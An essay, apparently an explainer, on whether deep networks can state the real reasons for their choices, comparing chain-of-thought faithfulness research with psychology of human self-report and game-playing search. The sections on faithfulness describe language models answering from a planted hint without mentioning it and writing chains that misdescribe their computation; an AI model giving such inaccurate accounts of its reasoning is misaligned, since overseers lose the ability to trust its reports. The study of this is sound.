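# Can deep networks give the reasons for their choices? Stated justifications and how they are tested

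## Choices, explanations and reasons: the basic terms

A deep network that receives a photograph of a dog may return just the label "dog". The label is right, but the output does not show why the network chose "dog" over "wolf". The same is true of a network that picks a chess move or chooses option C in an examination. People who make such choices usually owe others an explanation. A doctor who names a disease, for example, should be able to say what points to it. Researchers who study explanation in machine learning ask whether deep networks can explain their choices in this way, and how anyone could find out whether a given explanation is true.

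Some older AI programs made it easy to find the reasons for their choices. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s that diagnosed bloodstream infections, used rules written by people and could list the ones that had contributed to a diagnosis. A deep network consists of many layers of simple numerical units, and training on examples sets the strengths of the connections between them, so it has no written rules to list.

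### How a network arrives at a choice

The simplest unit is the perceptron, which the scientist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s and 1960s. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. With three inputs, the output is 1 when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 > \text{threshold}.$$

Engineering LibreTexts' *Perceptrons*, a chapter of an online textbook, applies this to the decision whether to go to a cheese festival. The inputs are good weather, a willing companion and nearby public transport, each 1 or 0, with weights of 6, 2 and 2. With a threshold of 5, good weather alone is enough because it contributes 6, while the other two together contribute only 4. With a threshold of 3, a companion and nearby transport are enough even in bad weather.

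With one unit, anyone can work out what mattered. Suppose the threshold is 5, the weather is good and a friend wants to come. "I went because my friend was coming" would sound sensible but be false, since at this threshold the friend never changes the outcome. Now suppose the threshold is 3 and all three conditions hold. Even "because the weather was good" becomes awkward, because the other two conditions add up to 4 points, which would have cleared the threshold without the good weather. Large networks raise both problems, but they involve too many sums for anyone to do by eye.

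Nobody has to choose the weights, either. In the basic learning procedure, as lecture notes from Pomona College describe it, the program computes the unit's output for each training example and, only when the output is wrong, shifts the weights and threshold towards the right answer. It then repeats the process. In a network with several layers, the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so later units weigh results that earlier units have computed in the same way. A network for photographs starts from the brightness of pixels, and its middle layers weigh quantities that no programmer named. All of these numbers can be inspected, but there is no translation from them into considerations that a person would recognise.

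A language model is a deep network that has learned to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To generate text, a program runs the network on the text so far, adds one of the tokens the network scores as likely, and repeats the process on the longer text. Because the output is text, it can include sentences about the model's own choices, unlike the output of an image classifier. Each token becomes input for all later tokens, so steps written before the answer may influence it. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, though it may still correctly describe what did.

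A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that leads to a final answer. The name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). One problem in the paper concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a sample question with only its answer, the model answered 27. When the sample included a worked solution, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Wei and colleagues wrote that such steps suggest how the model might have reached its answer, but they left open which computations support it.

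In 2022 researchers got models to write out their steps by giving them worked examples or simply telling them to think step by step. A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has been further trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, without such prompting. That training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and the training makes text like the rewarded attempts more probable. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the training favours chains that lead to right answers, whether or not they describe the model's computation correctly.

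### Recognition, deliberation and "pattern matching"

Like image classifiers, people can do things they cannot explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi remarked in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. Most people, for example, recognise a friend's face at once but could not write down how. Tasks of this sort were hard to program because nobody could state the rules. A network can learn them from examples instead, but the know-how is then stored in its weights, where it is no more explicit than it was in the person.

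The psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw no real difference between a physician who recognises a disease in a patient's expression and a small child who points and says "doggie" without knowing what the clues were. He called this fast, automatic, unconscious thinking System 1, and contrasted it with System 2, which is slow, effortful and calculating. Fabrizio Falchi, a researcher at the Italian institute ISTI-CNR, extends the comparison to deep networks, which he thinks perform a kind of artificial intuition. In 2009 Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist far friendlier to intuition, agreed that intuition can deserve trust without any reasons given if the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had long practice in it. Falchi thinks the same two conditions suit deep learning.

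*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that today's language models have no clear architectural division between an intuitive part and a logical part. The same weights produce the bare answer and the careful-looking steps. How the text looks is therefore weak evidence that the chain of thought is the machine's System 2. The steps count as deliberation only if they help produce the answer, and it takes an experiment to show that.

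The phrase "just pattern matching", often used to dismiss all such text, is unclear. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, object that studies discuss pattern matching without defining it precisely. They define it as swapping fragments that have had the same effect in the observed examples. Suppose a learner has seen "the capital of France" and "the city with the Louvre" lead to the same answer in questions about a river and about a mayor. It then sees a question about an airport with only the first phrase, and carries the answer over to the same question with the second. The "coverage" of the data is all the inputs that chains of such swaps connect to an observed input. A learner that relies on swaps alone has no basis for a reliable answer outside this coverage.

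To isolate the effect, Chang and colleagues trained small networks, similar to language models, on artificial tasks with randomly drawn rules, so that no other regularity could help. The networks quickly learned to swap two fragments that had behaved alike in many shared contexts. When there were few such contexts, accuracy lagged even after very long training. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50.

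The claim that a network matches patterns is about how far its correct answers extend. Even a pure pattern matcher can contain something that corresponds to a step, since the networks that succeeded in these experiments had internally grouped the fragments that led to the same intermediate result. Networks are also not limited to pattern matching by their construction. Engineering LibreTexts shows that a single perceptron can act as a NAND gate, from which any other logic gate can be built, so a network of perceptrons can compute any logical function. Which method a particular network has learned is an empirical question. Even establishing that it matches patterns would not identify *which* pattern decided a given case, and a reason for the choice would have to mention that pattern.

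### Three things called a reason

Much confusion about networks and their reasons comes from the ambiguity of the word "reason". Philosophers of action distinguish three kinds of reason. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, a motivating reason is what the agent took to count in its favour, and an explanatory reason explains why the action happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) has good examples of how the three can differ.

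Suppose a finance minister is considering a tax on sugary drinks. The tax would reduce obesity in children, which counts in its favour. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it would help her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks. Her press release about children's health could be entirely accurate even if children's health played no part in her decision.

In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. The consideration that moves him is her infidelity, which is not a fact, but the fact that he *believes* she was unfaithful explains the killing. An explanation can also cite something the person never considered. For example, an unnoticed prejudice may explain why a manager turned an applicant down.

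A justification states considerations that count in favour of a choice (normative reasons), whether or not they caused it. A minister's press release arguing that a tax will reduce obesity is a justification. If she chose the tax for her husband's sake and worked out the obesity argument afterwards, the press release is also a post-hoc rationalisation. Networks can produce both kinds of statement. A model that recommends the right drug and cites the right guideline has given a good normative reason, but something else in the patient's file may have produced the recommendation.

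It's much less clear that a network can have a *motivating* reason. On one influential view, an agent acts for a reason only if it sees something that counts in favor of the act. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined somebody who turns on a radio out of a brute disposition to do so, seeing nothing good in it. Such a person does not seem to act for a reason. An image classifier seems similar. Its label has causes, and an onlooker can justify the label by pointing to the ears and the muzzle, but nothing in the network obviously amounts to taking the ears as a reason for the label. A language model that writes out considerations before it answers is a harder case. Experiments don't need to settle this, because they can test the causal question of whether the factor the model named made a difference to its choice, a test that people's explanations of their own choices often fail too.

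### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers not to conflate two existing terms, "plausible" and "faithful". An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately represents the process that led the model to its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if engineers attach a second component to a network and train it to write explanations in the style of human ones, its explanations will tend to be plausible because it learned from human explanations, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases such as a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, which is more dangerous there than an unconvincing one.

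Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using people's ratings of explanations to evaluate faithfulness. Ratings measure only plausibility, since people who could tell by reading whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do their work does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would not show which words had influenced the answer.

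The definition is unclear about what it means for two models to share a "reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests in the literature rely on the unstated assumption that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. That is doubtful, since two pupils can give identical answers all year, one by calculating and the other from memory. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because any explanation simplifies, and they would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness than look for a single counterexample to reject a method.

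### Four conditions and a triangle

Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more exactly for chains of thought. A faithful chain must identify the causally important factors and describe the relations between them correctly, but it need not include every internal computation. They divide this standard into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

Their running example is to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that the perimeter is the sum of the sides and that it first needs to find the hypotenuse with Pythagoras's theorem. It calculates 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30 cm.

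Causal relevance requires each step to matter to the answer. One check is to replace a step with its negation. If somebody edits the chain so that it denies that the hypotenuse is 13 cm, and the model still finishes with 30, then the step about the hypotenuse was idle, however correct it was. (The check can mislead in the way that the festival example did at the lower threshold: a step that did contribute will look idle if a second route to the answer stood ready.)

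Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues add a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", to a question about the perimeter of a right triangle. A model may then work out the hypotenuse correctly, copy the false sum into the last line and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. The written steps look like a derivation, but the answer came from the hint. Such experiments are called hint tests, and researchers disagree about how much a model's failure to mention the hint proves.

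A chain is complete if it leaves out nothing that affected the answer. The triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 is a stock example in school geometry, and a model may well have memorised its perimeter. If the memorised 30 helps to determine the answer but the chain shows only a calculation using Pythagoras' theorem, the chain is incomplete. The written calculation may still have affected the answer, so a chain can meet the requirements of relevance and dependence without being complete.

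Soundness requires the steps to follow the standards of reasoning, whether of arithmetic, logic or law. A model violates it if it writes that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16 cm, then uses 13 without comment when adding up the sides, and gets 30. Using the stated 16 would give 33. Barez and colleagues also count this case as a failure of relevance and completeness, since the model must have corrected the error in some computation it did not write down.

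They are not quite consistent about soundness. They say it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but a little later they call all four conditions jointly necessary. Dropping the requirement seems right. If a model actually computes the hypotenuse as 16, writes that down and answers 33, its chain of thought accurately describes a bad calculation. Soundness bears on whether the stated reasons are good, while relevance, dependence and completeness bear on whether those reasons produced the answer. Evidence about soundness is much easier to collect. Wei and colleagues, for instance, read 50 chains of thought that had ended in correct answers to school mathematics problems, and found the logic and arithmetic correct in all but two. This count measures soundness but does not test the other three conditions.

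## How well people's stated reasons match the causes of their choices

People can also give a sound reason for a choice that was actually caused by something else. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly in experiments where they partly control what causes a choice and then ask people why they made it.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a consumer survey they staged in a shop. They laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied it when asked directly whether position might have affected their choice.

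Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, while trying to influence choices through the smell of clothes. They weren't sure of its cause, but guessed that shoppers habitually hold off on the first things they see in favour of later ones.

The result applies to the passers-by as a group. About a quarter of them would have picked the right-most pair even if position had no effect, so some of those who denied its influence were presumably right about themselves, but we can't tell which ones from the data. Hint tests on language models have much the same structure, with a planted cue in place of the position on the table.

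People also disagree about what the shoppers got wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. Suppose a shopper compared the stockings, thought the last pair had the finer knit, and chose it for that reason. Her report of the decision would be accurate, but she would be wrong about the stockings and would not know why the last pair had looked finer. This seems a fair defence of her honesty, and perhaps of her introspection. But her explanation is incomplete because it omits what made that pair look finer, and a rejected job applicant who asks for reasons wants to know what tilted the decision.

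### Reasons taken from shared theories

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging which factors would plausibly lead to such a choice, rather than by remembering how they made it. They base these judgements on theories of behaviour they mostly share with the people around them. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may just have asked himself why people enjoy parties. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that his only use of private information might be a quick check that his worst enemies weren't there.

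In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning such pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably affected their answers, but these reports bore little relation to the pairs' actual effects. Nobody reported an influence on some answers, while for others up to 2.4 times as many people reported one as the pairs had probably affected. If people agree that a suggested factor influenced them, that is therefore weak evidence that they had known about it.

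The psychologist Norman Maier had found something similar in 1931. His subjects had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third credited the swinging cord. Some subjects had first seen a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had shown to be useless. All of them said the useless hint had helped them and the real one hadn't.

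If reports come from shared theories, an outsider who knows only the general situation should identify the causes of a choice as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a fictitious job application. They varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had superb grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants read the file, judged the applicant in four respects, and said how each fact had affected each judgement. Other people, the observers, guessed without seeing the file how such facts would affect their own judgements. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

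| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants described the influences on their judgements of intelligence very well, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). For the other judgements, both groups gave similar answers that bore little relation to the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is no evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This is a test for privileged access, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a similar requirement for language models in *Can LLMs Introspect?*.

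These correlations are less decisive than they look. Each rests on only five facts, and averaging would hide any participant who had unusual reactions and reported them correctly. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

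### Explaining a choice one did not make

In a few cases an experimenter can show that a particular person's explanation is false. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to the right half. He then pointed to a related picture with each hand, a chicken with his right and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but the half that controlled his speech had not seen the snow. When they asked him about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

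In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found similar behaviour in healthy people who had not had the surgery. They showed 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph, and the participant explained the choice while looking at it. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

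Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches (13%) as they happened. The experimenters told them about the switches in an interview afterwards, and the total was still no more than 26% when it included any that participants then claimed to have noticed. Participants with unlimited time to choose noticed somewhat more switches than those with two or five seconds. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a switch.

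The reasons participants gave after the faces were switched sounded normal. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde woman. A few instead praised the original face's smile, even though the replacement looked solemn.

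Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, collected 480 further explanations from 80 people and looked for subtler differences by counting words and statistically comparing the meanings of the texts. They found very few. One participant said a substituted face had "a generous nose". Another said the woman looked kind and resembled a good friend.

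The data don't support the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention in their 2005 paper, on which people normally make up their reasons and truthful reporting is what needs arguing for. A false explanation that sounds like a true one doesn't make the true one false. Switching the photographs also puts a false premise into the question. Someone who is holding a photograph and hears "why did you choose her?" can sincerely list what is attractive about the face in hand. But a listener evidently can't rely on confidence or detail to tell an explanation of a real choice from an explanation of one that never happened.

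The effect extends beyond photographs to taste and smell. The Lund University dissertation *Choice Blindness* (2006) describes tests with two consumer goods in which people detected no more than a third of the switches. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite error, in which people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. They seem to have relied more on their action than on its outcome.

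### When people's reports are accurate

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports by distinguishing thinking aloud from explaining. In *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990), Hurlburt treats their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of how polarised the argument about introspection had become.

Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 aloud might say "20 times 36 is 720, 4 times 36 is 144, so 864". According to Ericsson and Simon, saying what she is already attending to may slow her down but doesn't change her method. If an experimenter asks her to explain why she splits the number up like that, she has to look for information the task didn't require, which can change how she works. If the experimenter asks afterwards about something she never attended to, she has no memory of it and can only infer an answer. The shoppers were probably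 in that position when the interviewers asked about the stockings.

However, what people say during a task can be accurate but incomplete. Thinking aloud wouldn't have helped the shoppers, because they weren't thinking about position and so would hardly have mentioned it.

Nisbett and Wilson could accept much of this. They granted that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and doubted only that people can observe the process that connects these things. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. That was presumably true, but it didn't explain how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

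They also expected people to identify a cause correctly when it was noticeable and plausible and had few plausible competitors. For example, if a stranger hits you and walks away, you will know why you dislike him. They expected people to be poor at recognizing the influence of the order in which things were seen, things that failed to happen (a colleague's lack of friendliness, say), tone of voice, and small causes of large effects. Delay makes people less accurate, because those who have forgotten the real cause will fall back on a stock explanation.

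Formal training also helps. Researchers have asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave each indicator in a set of cases, then compared the answers with weights estimated from their judgements. The stated and estimated weights differed seriously, but almost all the studies found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this agreement to teaching. A clinician who has learned how much a test score should count could state the rule before seeing any patients. They proposed also asking each stockbroker what weights a neighbouring stockbroker used, to see whether those answers predicted the first stockbroker's judgements as well as the weights he reported for himself.

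Researchers can estimate such weights from people's choices. If a renter pays €100 more a month for a flat that shortens her commute by 20 minutes, but refuses to pay it to save 5 minutes, the saving she considers worth €100 is somewhere between 5 and 20 minutes. Further choices would narrow the range. If she says she hardly considers the commute, her statement doesn't match her choices. The method goes wrong if people decide in different ways, since another renter may just take the cheapest flat and ignore everything else.

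In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues developed a version of the comparison between stated and actual weights that allows for different strategies. In five studies, people made choices and then reported how they believed they had made them. The researchers fitted computational models to each person's choices to infer which process that person had used. Morris presents the results as a challenge to the classic view that people have limited insight into how they decide, and has announced further work that claims evidence of direct introspection. Other researchers have since applied the comparison to language models.

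This is good evidence against a blanket distrust of people's reasons, but it doesn't contradict the stocking experiment. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports in cases like this, because rent and commuting time are on the list in front of the renter and everybody knows that they matter. It would be harder for them to explain a renter who correctly reports an unusual preference, perhaps for high ceilings, that no neighbour could have guessed. Even then, they could say that she remembers her past reactions to ceilings and doesn't need to observe herself deciding.

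### Experts who cannot say how they decide

Many experts never learned a rule they could state. Radiologists learn to recognise breast cancer from large numbers of labelled images, much as a network does. Hegdé and Bart (2018), in *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, write that radiologists find it nearly impossible to explain a decision precisely enough for someone else to reach the same one from the same image.

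To study the problem under controlled conditions, Hegdé and Bart trained volunteers to sort unfamiliar, computer-generated shapes into two categories, giving them only the correct label after each attempt. Volunteers qualified as experts when they recognised at least about 80% of one category and mistook no more than about 20% of the other for it, in three successive blocks of 40 trials. The experts then had to write an explanation of any length for every decision, and untrained people tried to sort the shapes using these explanations.

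The explanations helped only modestly. Those that pointed to a particular spot on the shape helped much more than those that described the shape as a whole. Neither the experts nor the untrained people could predict which explanations would be useful, and the untrained people rated an explanation more highly when they believed an expert had written it. Only 13 people took part in the project, so the details may not generalise. The experiment also measures whether an explanation is useful to somebody else, not whether it is faithful. An expert who relied on the overall shape might still have helped a beginner by mentioning a bump that usually goes with that shape.

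### What giving reasons is for

People ask each other for reasons all the time, even though they are unreliable about the causes of their choices. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasons serve a mainly social purpose. People give reasons to justify themselves and persuade others, and they evaluate other people's reasons to decide whom to believe. If this is right, we would expect people to put little effort into their own arguments but judge other people's strictly.

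Mercier tested this prediction with Johansson, Hall and Emmanuel Trouche in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), using a trick like the one with the photographs. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. Later they evaluated what they took to be other people's arguments, one of which was really their own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it was bad. So a reason can be useful even if it is an inaccurate account of its author's thinking, because other people can check whether it is a good one. They can check a machine's argument too, and a proof or medical recommendation that survives expert criticism is worth having whatever produced it. This doesn't help when the listener can't check the argument independently, or needs to know how the decision was made, for example whether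 an applicant's ethnicity affected it.

Stated reasons can also shape later choices, as the philosopher Uwe Peters argues in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2022). A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience gives her colleagues a standard to hold her to. If she hires someone less experienced next week, they can object, so she has a motive to stick to the reason she gave. Even if lack of experience wasn't why she rejected the first applicant, it can become a real reason for her later decisions. Peters argues that current AI systems don't bind themselves in this way, which makes them more opaque than people, even if people often misreport the causes of their choices.

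In the experiments of Vogel and colleagues, people's mistaken rejections changed their later preferences, so what people accept about their past choices can shape later ones. A language model's statement about one applicant normally leaves its weights unchanged, so the same network processes the next applicant's file. But developers could store the stated reasons and check later decisions against them, so this difference may not be permanent. A manager who gives a false reason and then starts to follow it has still given the first applicant a false explanation.

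### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), think that people often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. We accept a judge's explanation in terms of what she believed and considered important, without asking how her neurons produced the decision, although much of her thinking is hidden even from her. They would accept explanations of algorithms at the same level.

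An explanation of a network's decision surely doesn't need to list its weights, which would be useless to someone whose loan application the bank has refused. However, the experiments on human self-report don't justify a lower standard of *accuracy*. If a manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience when the real reason was the applicant's name, her explanation has the right level of detail but is false. Courts don't simply trust such explanations. They compare the manager's other decisions and question witnesses, because her own account may be wrong.

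Pacific Standard's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Explain Unconscious Decision-Making* goes further than Zerilli and colleagues, arguing that it is a mistake to demand reasons in words from either people or machines. According to the essay, a driver who misses a stop sign doesn't know the source of his error, whereas engineers can examine every computation in an AI system. That is true, but engineers can examine a computation without understanding it. The essay is also about systems that don't explain themselves in sentences, whereas language models do, and their explanations can mislead people in the same way as the driver's.

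Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), arguing that in some situations, such as automated transport, we should demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. If a human driver hits a pedestrian and says he took her for a shadow, other people know roughly when that mistake is likely, because they have similar eyes. But a network may misclassify pedestrians in conditions that would give no human any trouble, so the same explanation wouldn't tell engineers when the error will happen again. They would have to look into how the network works.

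The stocking and job-application experiments strengthen this argument. People explained their judgements of intelligence accurately because they had grown up with shared ideas of what intelligence is, and those ideas guided both the judgement and the explanation. A language model has learned human explanations from text, but its choices may not depend on the factors those explanations mention. So although a person's plausible reason is at least a decent guess in some familiar situations, a network's plausible reason needs separate evidence.

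The argument doesn't justify demanding more of every machine in every case. A poor film recommendation hardly needs an investigation, and we already expect more from a judge than from someone buying stockings. But stricter checks are easier to carry out on a network than on a person. An engineer with access to the network can run the same application again with only the name changed, which is impossible with a manager who has already made the decision and remembers it.

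## Recognition and search in networks that play board games

In board games, researchers can set up the same position as often as they like, change one thing and see whether the program still picks the same move. Some game programs also have one part that recognises promising moves and another that works out consequences, so researchers can switch off either part and measure how much weaker the program becomes.

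### How AlphaGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. AlphaGo combines two deep networks with a search.

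The policy network receives a position and gives every legal move a probability. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, so each probability estimates how likely such a player would be to choose that move. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time in games it had not trained on.

The value network also receives a position but returns a single number that estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the outcomes. They then had the program play against itself and took only one position from each of 30 million games.

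The search builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest total of

$$Q + u, \qquad u \propto \frac{P}{1+N}.$$

$Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, and $N$ is the number of earlier visits. The bonus $u$ therefore favours moves that the policy network rates highly, but shrinks with each visit. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it by averaging the value network's output with the result of a quick game that a much cruder policy plays to the end. It then updates $Q$ for every move on the path. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

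### A small search tree

Suppose a chess program of this kind can either capture a pawn or defend its king. The policy network gives the capture a probability of 0.8 and the defence 0.2. For simplicity, assume that the bonus is exactly $P/(1+N)$ and that only the value network evaluates positions, always from the program's side.

| Simulation | Total for capturing | Total for defending | Line explored | Evaluation |
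|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.80 = 0.80 | 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 | Capture | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | 0.20 | Capture, then a queen check by the opponent | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.10 + 0.27 = 0.17 | 0.20 | Defend | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | Defend, then the likeliest reply | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.25 + 0.07 = 0.32 | Defend, then another reply | +0.25 |

The capture looks good until the second simulation reaches the queen check, which lowers its average from 0.5 to −0.1. After five simulations the defence has three visits and the capture two, so the program defends, against the policy network's first preference. (A real search runs far longer, and AlphaGo's full bonus also grows with the total number of visits, so the search eventually returns to neglected moves.)

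This tree supports a reason of the form "if I capture, the queen check follows and I'm losing". We can test whether the program chose its move for that reason by changing the −0.7 to +0.5 and running the search again. The capture's total then stays well above 0.20 and the program captures, so the check made the difference.

The policy network alone outputs only the 0.8, which means at most that about four in five strong players would capture here. That is some evidence for the move, but it doesn't identify anything good about it. The search doesn't entirely remove this problem, because its line ends in an evaluation of −0.7 for which the value network outputs no reason either. A person would want to add that the check wins a rook, say, but the tree contains no such description.

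The path with the most visits in a search, which chess players call the principal variation, shows how the program expects play to continue. Silver and colleagues print one from an informal game between AlphaGo and Fan Hui, the European champion. Fan Hui didn't play the reply that AlphaGo had predicted, but when he commented on the game afterwards he preferred it to his own. A line like this is easy to check on a board, but it's an incomplete explanation because the visit counts depend on all the lines the search explored.

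Falchi treats AlphaGo's networks as its System 1 and its tree search as its System 2. On the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead corresponds to winning about 79% of games, the policy network rated 1517 without any search. A search that used only quick games and simple hand-designed patterns, with neither deep network, rated 1457. The complete program rated 2890. The comparison with System 2 is apt if it means that the search works out consequences, but without the deep networks the search was no stronger than the policy network alone.

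A policy network that plays better by itself can be worse inside the search. AlphaGo's original policy network learned from human games. After further training through self-play, the new version beat the original in more than 80% of games, yet the original worked better in the full program. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas the further training concentrated on a single best one.

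### Strong chess without a search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, a leading search-based engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict these 15 billion estimates. To choose a move, their program runs the network once for each legal move, without looking at the opponent's replies, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

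The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data, so memorised positions can't account for the result. Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest the rating was lower because people resign lost games that programs play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

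The same study also measured how much search adds to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing itself, and to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles.

| System | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
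| Leela, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, the engine it learned from | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search still helps a lot, but networks keep much of their playing strength without it. They can even recognise facts that seem to require long calculation. One example is the fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, a 2024 paper on Leela's networks, shows a network that correctly evaluates a fortress as a draw and finds the only move that preserves the draw.

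The searchless program could also fail to finish a game it was winning. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, so it couldn't distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five. Because it kept no plan from one move to the next, it could switch between winning plans indefinitely. The researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99% and Stockfish also evaluated them as winning. The program's results in won positions therefore depend partly on search.

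### Later moves inside a single pass

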